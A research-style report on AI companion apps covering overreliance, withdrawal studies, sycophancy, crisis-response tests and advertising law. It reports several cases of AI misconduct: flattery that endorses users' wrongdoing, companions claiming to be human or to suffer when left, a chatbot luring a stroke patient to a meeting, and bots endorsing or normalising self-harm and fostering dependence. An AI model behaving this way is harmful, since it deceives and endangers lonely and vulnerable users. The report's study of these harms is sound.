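*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate harmless reliance from worrying reliance. It defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and doesn't consider this a problem in itself. Reliance becomes overreliance when it grows more intense or compulsive, shuts out other sources of support, or weakens a person's ability to decide for themselves. The paper also distinguishes this behaviour from the harm that may follow. For example, a man who asks his companion to approve every decision shows signs of overreliance, and he is harmed if he later stops trusting his own judgement.

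The researchers looked for 14 behavioural signs of overreliance in 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They excluded pure role-play, where a user may be speaking as a fictional character. At least one sign appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%) and visible harm appeared in 12 (10.5%), so at least 60 of the 72 conversations with signs of overreliance contained no visible harm. The signs appeared in only 9.8% of users' messages.

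Both figures need careful reading. The 63.2% includes conversations with only a single sign. The harm figure could be too low, since a user who has lost a friend or a night's sleep may never mention it to the chatbot. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, half had chat histories covering about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show whether someone's reliance is growing.

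This work may be useful for monitoring. Openly available language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies respond to repeated or combined signs rather than to a single message. Repetition is a sensible criterion, because almost anyone might ask a companion for comfort after a bad day.

There is also a good case for not treating reliance as a harm. Many older people rely on a befriender's weekly call, and no charity would count it as a failure if they missed the volunteer. Suppose a housebound man talks to ElliQ every morning, sleeps well and still sees his daughter on Sundays. He relies on the robot much as he relies on his radio, and persuading him to use it less would take away a pleasure for no obvious gain.

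This argument is convincing as long as he has other company and can count on keeping the robot. It is weaker if the companion has displaced the people he used to see, because losing it would leave him with nobody. He also depends on the manufacturer, which can change or discontinue the product without his agreement. A trial should therefore record lost sleep, lost contact and failed attempts to stop as harms, and treat reliance as a reason to find out what would happen if the companion were withdrawn.

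### Withdrawal as a test

A withdrawal test stops people's access to a companion for a set time and measures how they react. Researchers would recruit established users and follow them for a week of normal use. They would then randomly assign half to a two-week break while the rest kept using the companion. Every day, both groups would rate their distress, loneliness and urge to use the companion, and record whom they had seen and whether they had used another chatbot. They would continue these daily reports for two weeks after access returned.

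effect of the break = change among people who stop − change among people who continue

Suppose distress on a 10-point scale rises from 3 to 5 within three days among people who stop using the companion and stays at 3 among those who continue, so the break has added 2 points. If distress returns to 3 by the tenth day, people missed the companion and then adjusted. If it is still at 5 after two weeks and they are sleeping badly, emotional dependence is a more likely explanation. If distress stays low and contact with friends increases, that would suggest the companion had been taking up time they could spend with people.

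Some distress is normal after losing anything enjoyable, so the study could include a third group who give up something else they do every day, such as a favourite game. If people miss the companion no more than others miss the game, there is little reason to call this emotional dependence. With about 175 people in each group at the end, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups.

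The ChatGPT experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that a two-week break is feasible. Its participants became less lonely and their general mood hardly changed, so there was no sign of widespread distress. But most of them used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and the people who would have found a break hardest probably didn't volunteer. A test with companion users should report how many refuse to take part and how many go back to the companion before the break ends, since both may be signs of dependence.

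A break from the companion could hurt the users researchers most want to study. Researchers should exclude people with recent suicidal thoughts, call participants during the first few days, and restore access to anyone who asks. These precautions would make the test safer but less informative about the most vulnerable users. Participants would also know that the companion was coming back, so the test would probably underestimate the distress of losing it for good.

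### When a service changes or closes

Real closures show how people react when the loss may be permanent. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate, in which users described losing a relationship and some reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems.

A companion can also remain available but seem like a different person. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, and many users complained that characters they had known for months had turned cold. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. Because the app kept running, the complaints suggest that some users were attached to a particular personality and not just to having something to talk to. A withdrawal test that only switches an app off would not measure this kind of loss.

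These cases show that a closure or an update can cause distress, but not how often it does. Users who weren't upset had little reason to post about the change or volunteer for an interview. Without measurements from before the change, it is also hard to tell how much of the distress was new.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that users of a large service can face the same risk. Futurism reported that the company announced it on 12 October 2026. In early December the company said that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. Adults have therefore faced uncertainty but have not yet lost the service. Under-18s' accounts will not transfer to the buyer, so younger users could lose their characters and chat histories.

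The sale could provide better evidence than the earlier closures did. Researchers could survey users before the new owner makes any changes and again afterwards, then compare users whose characters changed with those whose characters did not. The study wouldn't be randomised, but it would have a baseline measurement.

### Endings in befriending

Befriending relationships also end, and services usually plan for this, as Age UK Norfolk does with its closing letter. In the Texas trial, participants knew from the start that the calls would last four weeks.

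In HEAL-HOA, the befriended group's average loneliness hardly changed in the two months after the calls ended, which is some reassurance about planned endings. In London, befriended patients still had more social contact than the comparison group six months after the programme. Neither result suggests that people generally became worse off when their volunteer left, although an average can hide a few who did.

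Abrupt endings are probably harder. In *A feasibility RCT protocol of the MATILDA intervention to support older adults*, Taggart, Hassiotis and colleagues (2026) warn that befriending relationships may stop suddenly and leave older people with an intellectual disability distressed and "socially adrift". They don't estimate how often this happens. In their own programme, one or two mentors help each person join an existing local group, such as a walking club, in the hope that the person will still have the group when the mentoring ends.

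A relationship with an AI companion has no natural end. Knox and colleagues describe a Replika user who worried about what would become of the character if the conversations stopped. They suggest that a gentler story about the ending might help, citing Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected Tamagotchi died, but some of the pets grew up, found a partner and left home. The idea is speculative, and many users would object to a companion designed to leave them.

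Preparing for the endings that will happen anyway would be less intrusive. Before closing an app, a company could give several months' notice, let users keep a copy of their conversations, and direct those with nobody else to a befriending service. To test what helps, it could give every user the same notice, offer a planned series of farewell conversations to a random half, and compare the two groups' distress and loneliness before the closure, a week after it and three months later.

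## Accuracy in what companions say and in detecting danger

Most trials of AI companions measure how users feel, but a false answer can make someone feel better. A lonely man who is told that his chest pain is only stress and that his daughter was wrong to be angry with him might feel relieved but be worse off for believing it. Accuracy therefore needs its own tests, and for a companion it has four parts, each measured differently.

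| Part of accuracy | Example of a failure | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about health and the world | Telling a user to stop a medicine they need | Share of wrong answers to questions with known answers |
| Facts about itself | Claiming to be a person or a licensed therapist | Share of false answers when a user sincerely asks what it is |
| Independent judgement | Taking the user's side in every quarrel | How often it endorses actions that most people think are wrong |
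| Recognising danger | Missing a hint of suicidal thoughts | Shares of people in danger whom it recognises and directs to help, and false alarms among everyone else |

In tests from 2025 and 2026, companion apps handled crises much worse than most general assistants. Evidence about companions on the other three parts is thinner because researchers have mostly tested general language models.

### Facts and a warm tone

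Companies want companions to sound warm, which may make them less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five language models on conversations with replies rewritten in a warmer style. They asked the original and retrained models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

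The warm versions gave more wrong answers, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on the medical questions. The increases reported in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, are well above these averages. When the user also said they felt sad, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Warm models were also more likely to agree when a user suggested a wrong answer. Both results are worrying for companions, whose users are often unhappy when they start a chat.

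Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, not retraining itself, caused the problem.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the claim that training models to be warm makes them less accurate. They retrained three models on a larger set of conversations without changing the tone, and most scores still fell. One model's accuracy on medical exam questions dropped from 68% to 58% after training on the original replies and to 59% after training on warm ones. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between casual training conversations and factual test questions.

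However, their own results suggest that warmth sometimes reduces accuracy. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, with no retraining, its score on general-knowledge questions fell from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about emotional subjects and direct about facts avoided this loss. A companion can probably be both kind and accurate, but its maker would have to test the finished product to know. The test should include medical questions from people who sound upset and from people who sound calm.

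### What companions say about themselves

Knox and colleagues cite reports of companions saying they are hurt or afraid when users neglect or delete them. The Replika user who worried about the character's future wrote that the character had said it would be alone. Knox and colleagues suggest that companies may design companions to help users suspend disbelief about whether the character has emotions. These examples don't show how often companions make such claims.

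It is easy to check a companion's claim to be human or to hold a licence, but harder to check claims about its feelings, because nobody has a reliable test for whether software feels anything. Makers have no evidence that their companions suffer when users leave, so a companion shouldn't say as a fact that it does. Researchers could ask each product a fixed set of sincere questions on the first day and again after several weeks, and count the unsupported answers. They would need to exclude role-play, where the user wants the companion to stay in character.

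A professional title can also make a companion seem safer than it is. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested three Character.AI characters in simulated suicidal crises. The therapist character produced at least five instances of harmful behaviour in 92.5% of conversations, compared with 86.7% for the bully character.

### Companions that always agree

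Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

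The models endorsed the harmful acts described in the statements, such as forging a supervisor's signature, in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. Only a median of 1,432 replies per model, out of 6,560 statements, took a side, so the share of all replies that endorsed harm was much lower.

The team then tested how flattery affects people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 American adults discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Some had a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the rest had one that did not. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75).

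Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again, by 0.61 points. Wanting to return after one conversation, which the paper's title calls dependence, is much milder than needing a companion to feel well. But users' wish to return gives companies a reason to keep their products flattering.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the difference could come from flattery making people less willing to make peace or from criticism making them more willing. Either way, people who want to repair a friendship would do better with a companion that sometimes disagrees. Someone with few friends could lose much of their company through one unrepaired quarrel, though an experiment with a single conversation can't show whether flattery leads to isolation.

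Evidence on companions themselves is more limited. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a pilot study in which fictional teenagers proposed six harmful plans to ten bots. The two companions endorsed 58% of the plans on average, and the eight therapy bots endorsed 25%. Two companions are too few to represent the market.

### Honest labels and felt comfort

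Telling people that a message comes from an AI seems to make it less comforting. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, by Shi and colleagues, cites an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) which found that AI can make people feel heard, but less so when its message is labeled as AI. Similarly, in the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, students felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI.

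Cheng and colleagues found a similar drawback in another of their experiments. They showed 801 people advice written by AI, but told some of them that a person had written it. Those people rated the advice 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their trust in the adviser's integrity was 1.09 points higher. But telling people that the advice came from AI did not significantly weaken the effect of flattery on their judgement.

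Honesty about being software can make a companion less comforting without making its advice safer. Even so, a companion shouldn't give a false answer to a user who sincerely asks what it is. People need to know what they are talking to when they decide how much to rely on it, and comfort based on a false belief may vanish when they learn the truth. A label on every message is harder to justify, because adults who download Replika arguably already know it is software, and constant reminders may only make it less enjoyable.

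To look for a balance, researchers could randomly vary how often a companion mentions that it is software, then measure users' loneliness and what they believe about the companion. The same kind of trial could test Shi and colleagues' proposal for a brief notice when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support.

Disclosure laws deal with only one of the four parts of accuracy. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial on companion chatbots, argues that a distressed teenager's safety depends on how the chatbot responds, not on reminders or written policies.

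### Responses to a crisis

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 15 companions and 10 general assistants. A researcher posed as a teenager in three situations: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

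Liao and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, with 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were either having suicidal thoughts or planning to act on them. The test covered Replika, the three Character.AI characters and four general assistants. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated the replies.

| Test and measure | Companions | General assistants |
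|---|---|---|
| Brewster and colleagues: appropriate response | 22% | 83% |
| Brewster and colleagues: top rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |
| Brewster and colleagues: recognised the need for urgent care | 40% | 90% |
| Brewster and colleagues: referred the user to specific help | 11% | 73% |
| Liao and colleagues: referred the user to crisis help | 5.4% | 82.9% |

The low rating for empathy is surprising, since companions are supposed to offer it. The companions also did worse as the danger increased. Liao and colleagues report that the Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62–88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17–28% when the person was making plans.

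Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok 4.3, a general assistant, recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but produced at least five instances of harmful behaviour in 82.5%, which is within the companions' range of 76.7% to 92.5%. GPT-5.5 produced that much harmful behaviour in 16.7% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10%. A maker that reports only how often its product detects danger would therefore leave out important evidence about the product's safety.

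These exact rates depend on GPT-5.4's ratings. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions it used, but that doesn't show it applied them correctly. It may also rate GPT-5.5 too favourably because the same company made both models. But Brewster's paediatricians found a similar gap between companions and assistants, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be a product of GPT-5.4's errors.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had nine simulated users with problems such as depression, trauma or an eating disorder talk to Replika. They classified 15.2% of its 1,674 replies as harmful. In conversations about purging and similar behaviour, the rate was 62.5%. Replika often echoed or normalised what the user said. Its replies mostly expressed curiosity or care, and almost never the disapproval a friend might show if someone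 described starving themselves.

The share of replies that are harmful looks much lower than the share of conversations that contain a harmful reply. If 15.2% of replies were harmful and each reply were independent, 96% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one. Harmful replies cluster in certain subjects, so the true share would be lower.

Chatbots respond better to direct statements than to hints. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports significant improvement in responses to explicit statements such as "I want to end it". In the pilot study of ten bots, all responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity".

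### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Two numbers measure how well software detects people in danger. Sensitivity is the share of people in danger for whom it raises an alert. Specificity is the share of people not in danger for whom it raises none.

Suppose a companion has 100,000 users, of whom 500 are in danger, and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
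|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 450 | 995 | 1,445 |
| No alert | 50 | 98,505 | 98,555 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The detector finds 450 people and misses 50. It also raises 995 false alarms, because 1% of a very large group is still a lot of people. The share of alerts that are right is

true alerts ÷ all alerts = 450 ÷ 1,445 = 31%

A company could truthfully advertise its detector as "99% specific" even if more than two thirds of its alerts were wrong. At 99.9% specificity, the detector would raise only about 100 false alarms, and 82% of its alerts would be right.

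Whether 31% is acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their home could frighten them and discourage them from mentioning a bad day again. A companion could therefore respond gently to weak signs of danger and reserve stronger action for clear ones.

The tests by Brewster's and Liao's teams can't measure how often a companion would raise false alarms, because every simulated user was in trouble. A chatbot that answered every message with a helpline number would have the best possible referral rate. Future tests should include users who are sad but safe, such as a widow who says she misses her husband terribly, and check that the companion simply talks to them.

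### From an alert to help

Detection is only half an outcome, because an alert protects nobody until it leads to help:

people helped = people in danger × share detected × share of those who then get help

In the example, better follow-up would help far more people than better detection. The app detects 450 of the 500 people in danger. Suppose it shows them a helpline number and one in ten calls it. Then 45 people get help, and a perfect detector would raise this only to 50. But 270 people would get help if staff instead rang everyone with an alert and reached six in ten of those 450.

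The Texas trial had such a follow-up path, so the students who made the calls didn't have to handle a crisis alone. After each of the students' 34 alerts, the charity's staff were to make sure that the person got a follow-up call, and in one case they passed a safety concern on to state services. Kahlon and colleagues don't report how many of the problems were solved.

*Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review, describes proposals for chatbots to include local helpline numbers and let users add contact details for trusted relatives. Some commercial chatbots offer support from mental health professionals, though usually for a fee. Letting users choose a contact in advance would fit a companion app's promise of privacy better than an unexpected call from a stranger.

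Having staff follow up would also cost money. If the 1,445 alerts in the example came in one week and each took 20 minutes, they would take about 480 hours, the work of 12 full-time staff. That cost may tempt companies to rely on a phone number alone.

### Test conversations and months of real use

Simulated users are useful because researchers can test every product with the same crisis without putting anyone at risk. But simulated users tend to stay on topic. A real person may mention giving away a pet in March, talk about football for a while, and then in June joke about not being around for Christmas. A 20-turn test can't show whether a companion would connect the remarks about the pet and Christmas.

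Real users also build up a relationship. Juneja and Lomidze partly reproduced this by having each simulated user get to know Replika before the risky conversations began, but for far less than the year over which Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbots more intensely at the start confided in them more a year later. Users may therefore reveal a danger only after months of use, when the companion's stored memory and way of responding differ from those on a new account.

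The chatbot's behaviour can also change over that time. Shi and colleagues cite Senate testimony from the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the family, the chatbot had gradually presented itself as the person who knew him best. One case can't show how common this is, but a short test would miss a gradual change like this.

The rates from simulated crises also don't apply to ordinary users, most of whom are not in danger. Surveys can cover real use but depend on respondents' memory and interpretation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Without the conversations, nobody can check what the chatbots wrote or how the teenagers phrased their messages.

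The most direct check would be for clinicians to review real conversations, with users' consent, including those that raised no alert. In the example, only 50 of the 98,555 people without an alert are in danger, so clinicians would have to review about 2,000 people's conversations to find one missed case. They could find more by reviewing mainly conversations that the detector scored just below its alert threshold, along with a smaller random sample of the rest.

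## Legal proof for advertised benefits

In the United States, a company must have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices most US advertising, generally expects randomised trials to support claims of health benefits. Trials so far give little evidence of lasting relief from loneliness, so a company that promises it takes a legal risk. California's and New York's laws on AI companions don't add to this duty, because they deal with disclosure and crises.

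### Evidence before the ad

The FTC (1984) explains in its policy statement on substantiation why advertisers must have evidence for a claim before making it. A factual claim implies that the company has a good reason for it, and customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none. A company without evidence therefore breaks the law even if its claim turns out to be true.

Suppose an app maker advertises in January that its companion reduces loneliness, and runs its first trial in June. A good result might persuade the FTC not to sue, or to seek a narrower order, but it wouldn't make up for the evidence the company lacked in January.

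The duty covers what an ad implies as well as what it states. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* says that claims are identified from the "net impression" that an ad's words, pictures and product name leave on reasonable members of its audience. If the ad has several reasonable meanings, the company needs evidence for each. The guidance also says that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. The same could apply to very lonely people. Under its deception policy, the FTC doesn't have to prove that an ad fooled anyone, only that it is likely to mislead.

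According to the guidance, adding "may" or "helps" does not qualify a claim enough, and customers tend to read "promising" or "preliminary" as praise. The guidance also counts press releases and interviews as advertising, so the remark by Meela's investor that a call feels like a "catch-up with a friend" could fall under the same rules as a paid ad.

A company that cites evidence for an advertised benefit must have at least the evidence it cites. Intuition Robotics' claim that ElliQ "reduced loneliness by 95%" would probably not meet this standard, because it comes from a survey of users' opinions.

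### What counts as scientific evidence

When an ad doesn't mention any particular evidence, the FTC weighs six factors to decide how much evidence the advertiser needs: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of the evidence, and the amount that experts consider reasonable. For health and safety claims, the FTC generally requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence".

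The law firm Covington's *FTC Issues New Guidance on Health-Related Claims* (2023) summarises that standard. Experts in the relevant condition must conduct and evaluate the research objectively, using accepted methods. The research must also be good and extensive enough to support the claim when considered with all the other reliable evidence. A company therefore couldn't rely on the favourable six-week trial with college students and ignore the Replika trial, which found no clear benefit.

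FTC staff now say that claims of health benefits generally need support from randomised trials, though they set no minimum number. Industry lawyers object that this goes beyond the law. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* points out that the previous guidance, from 1998, described such trials only as the most reliable evidence. The supplement industry's Council for Responsible Nutrition has petitioned the FTC to clarify that trials are not a fixed requirement.

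Courts have accepted some of the government's demands for clinical trials and rejected others. In a New Jersey case against Bayer, the judge rejected the government's demand for randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind trials of the specific product (Harrison, 2017). In a 2015 case about pomegranate juice, a federal appeals court let the FTC require one randomised trial for claims about disease, but not two in every case. The staff guidance is not legally binding.

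A maker of AI companions could hardly run a double-blind trial anyway, but it would struggle to defend a claim without any comparison group.

### Whether relief from loneliness is a health benefit

An ad for an AI companion can make a health claim even though loneliness is not a disease. The FTC draws no sharp line between kinds of health claim, and its guidance covers health apps. Much depends on the ad's wording. Replika's invitation to "calm anxiety" is about health, but an ad that offers "someone to talk to at night" only describes a service.

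A promise to reduce loneliness falls between a health claim and an ordinary product claim. There is a good case for treating it as a health claim, because the World Health Organization links loneliness to illness and early death, and companies often mention anxiety or depression in the same ad. If a court disagreed, the company would still need a reasonable basis for its promise. The FTC would then ask what evidence loneliness researchers consider adequate. Those researchers already use randomised trials, so the two standards might require similar evidence in practice.

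The table applies the test to an invented line for each of the four kinds of claim.

| Claim | Invented line | What customers might understand | What the company would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief in the moment | "Feel less lonely after one chat" | The chat itself brings relief | A randomised comparison with loneliness measured after a chat |
| Lasting fall in loneliness | "Beat loneliness in 30 days" | They will be less lonely in general, and stay that way | A randomised comparison that measures usual loneliness after 30 days and again later |
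| As good as a person | "As comforting as calling a friend" | It relieves loneliness as well as a friend does | A direct comparison with calls to friends |
| Safe | "A safe place to talk, day or night" | It is private, does no harm and responds well in a crisis | Crisis tests, records of harm, and data practices that match the promise |

Only the first line has strong evidence behind it, from Julian De Freitas's experiments with his team's own chatbot, Jessie. Another company would have to show that its product works in the same way. *The Ad Standard* (2026), from the law firm Simpson Thacher, reports that the advertising industry's self-regulatory body applied similar reasoning to supplements in 2026. The body found that tests of an ingredient did not support claims such as "supports brain health" for the finished product. A language model is comparable to an ingredient, since De Freitas's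 three chatbots all ran on GPT-4 but had very different effects on loneliness.

The duty covers only objective claims, so it might not apply to the third line if customers took that line as an obvious exaggeration. In a post quoted in *Succor borne every minute*, Michael Atleson, of the FTC's advertising division, nonetheless wrote that AI girlfriends are "neither girls nor friends" and warned companies against overstating what such products are.

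For the fourth line, FTC staff say that a company that presents a health product as safe should also disclose any significant risks.

### The FTC's orders to chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about AI companions: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It did not send orders to the makers of Replika, Nomi, ElliQ or Meela. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to reply under oath.

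The FTC required the companies to produce each materially different advertising statement they had made about their companions' capabilities, accuracy and risks, and to explain any claims about characters presented as licensed professionals. It also asked which negative effects they had tested for before and after launch, what thresholds they had used, and their reasons for rejecting any safeguards.

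The order also covers use and income. Companies had to describe any features designed to lengthen conversations and report the median and 95th percentile of users' daily minutes with a companion. The 95th percentile would show how much the heaviest users talk.

These questions could produce much better evidence on harm than researchers have now. They are less useful on benefits, because the items on advertising and testing don't specifically cover evidence that users become less lonely. A general question about research before launch might produce some.

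The FTC issued the orders as part of a study. The *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) says that the study has no specific law enforcement purpose, but that the FTC should act if later investigations show that a company broke the law. Results may take years. The FTC's study of social media and video services took almost four years, from orders in December 2020 to a report in September 2024. The FTC will publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so the public may never learn what a particular company found.

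The leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (February 2026) asked the FTC to extend the study to older and disabled people. They pointed out that the order puts everyone aged 25 or over into one group, so the figures can't show how a companion affects people in their eighties. Their letter describes a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, impaired by a stroke, who suffered fatal injuries on his way to meet a chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was a real person and had given him an address.

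### The complaint about Replika

In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. Their complaint is 67 pages long, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). One of the groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, summarises it in *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025).

The groups allege that Replika's ads often misstate scientific research and promise emotional and therapeutic benefits that nobody has clinically validated. They say the ads also make unsupported claims about language teaching and financial coaching. Some testimonials allegedly came from made-up users, with real people's social media handles added to make them look genuine. Elsewhere in the complaint, the groups allege that Replika's design encourages emotional dependence and pressures users to pay for upgrades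 at emotional moments.

Replika did not respond to TIME's requests for comment (Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*). The claims in the complaint remain allegations by groups that campaign for stricter rules, and the FTC doesn't have to act on them.

The summary doesn't identify the studies that Luka allegedly misstated, but an ad could easily overstate a real result. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3%, or about 30 people, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Those reports deserve serious attention, but the survey had no comparison group, so it couldn't support an ad saying Replika is "proven to prevent suicide."

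Misstating a study is also a separate offence from making a claim without evidence. The FTC can use research published after an ad appeared to show that a claim is false, but when it argues that a claim lacked support, it looks mainly at what evidence the company had beforehand. Luka could therefore defend itself against the charge that it lacked evidence by producing adequate research that it held when the ads ran.

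The case would also depend on how customers understood the ads. Encode, another of the groups, says Replika promises a girlfriend and therapist who will cure loneliness and treat mental illness. That promise is much stronger than "calm anxiety", so the FTC might need a customer survey to show that customers understood the ads that way.

### A court limits the FTC's route to refunds

On 20 March 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that the FTC can't decide deceptive-advertising cases in-house. The case concerned Intuit's ads for "free" tax software. An administrative judge at the FTC had heard it, and the agency had then imposed a 20-year order on the company.

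The court reasoned that deceptive advertising resembles fraud, which is a matter for the ordinary courts. Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Holds U.S. FTC’s In-House Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claim Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the court relied on an earlier Supreme Court ruling about the financial regulator. According to PPC Land's *Fifth Circuit kills FTC's in-house TurboTax order and threatens its enforcement model*, the court cancelled the order but did not dismiss the case, which the FTC can pursue in federal court.

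The Fifth Circuit's ruling doesn't change the duty to hold evidence, and the FTC can still ask a court to stop an ad. Refunds are the main problem, because in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from going straight to court for customers' money in ordinary deception cases. According to Simpson Thacher, that left only the FTC's in-house proceedings, unless the company had also broken a specific rule or statute. According to Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026), the ruling applies only in that court's region, but companies elsewhere are likely to raise the same objection. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has asked Congress to restore the power to obtain refunds.

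For a companion app, the FTC might therefore recover money more easily over billing than over a false promise about loneliness. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, says the FTC used a separate statute on online subscriptions to obtain more than $1.5 billion for consumers from Amazon alone. An FTC rule against fake testimonials also took effect in October 2024. If the testimonials in the Replika complaint ran after that date, they could expose Luka to greater financial penalties than its use of research would.

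Customers and states can also sue under state consumer law. In a 2026 class action listed by Simpson Thacher, customers allege that a genetic testing company had no scientific basis for its accuracy claims. Lonely users could bring a similar case against the maker of an AI companion.

### Wellness product or medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent largely by the maker's claims. It generally does not regulate low-risk wellness products, such as apps for relaxation or managing stress. "Feel less lonely" would probably count as a wellness claim, but "treats depression" would not. "Calm anxiety" could refer to everyday nerves or to an anxiety disorder, so its classification would depend partly on the rest of the ad.

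Marketing an AI companion as behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder is expensive. The FDA's rule for such software requires clinical data on the therapy as the software delivers it, and the maker needs clearance before selling it. The developers of Rejoyn, a depression app the FDA cleared in 2024, compared it with a sham app in a randomised trial, a stricter comparison than the waiting-list control groups common in research on mental health apps.

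A maker can avoid the FDA's requirements by choosing its words carefully, but the FTC still requires evidence for health claims, even if the product is labeled "wellness." FTC staff apply the same approach to these claims however the FDA classifies the product.

### British and European rules

Britain's advertising code imposes a similar duty. Advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before an ad appears, and evidence for health claims should include human trials where relevant. The Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded body, can order a company to withdraw an ad but can't fine it. Since April 2025, however, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of global turnover for misleading customers, without going to court first. That gives it a quicker route to a financial penalty than the FTC has.

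The European Union's rules put less emphasis on when a company collects its evidence. Its directive on unfair commercial practices bans misleading claims but doesn't explicitly require a company to have collected evidence before advertising. The directive lets courts and national authorities demand evidence that a factual claim is accurate, and they can treat the claim as false if the company provides none or too little.

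Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets evidence standards for health services that buy digital tools. It asks for stronger evidence for tools that treat or diagnose a condition than for those that provide information or encourage healthy living. For treatment, it looks for studies with a comparison group, preferably randomised. An AI companion sold to treat depression would face the stricter requirements, while one sold only for company would probably face the lighter ones.

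Consumer apps can ignore the NICE framework because it is not a law. But buyers can refuse a product that doesn't meet it, which makes the framework useful when services like Meela and ElliQ sell to institutions. A care home could ask for trial results before signing a contract, without waiting for a regulator to investigate an ad.

### State laws on AI companions

California and New York have passed laws specifically for AI companions. Neither requires a company to show that its product reduces loneliness or helps users in any other way.

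| | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Disclosure | Tell users it is AI if they could reasonably think it is human, and remind known minors every three hours | Tell users it is not human at the start and every three hours in long conversations |
| Crisis procedure | Have and publish a procedure for suicidal thoughts, with referral to crisis services | Have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with referral to crisis services |
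| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | The state attorney general can seek penalties |
| Proof of benefit | None | None |

California comes closest to an evidence standard in its reporting rules. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. These reports could show how many users receive a referral, but not whether they get help.

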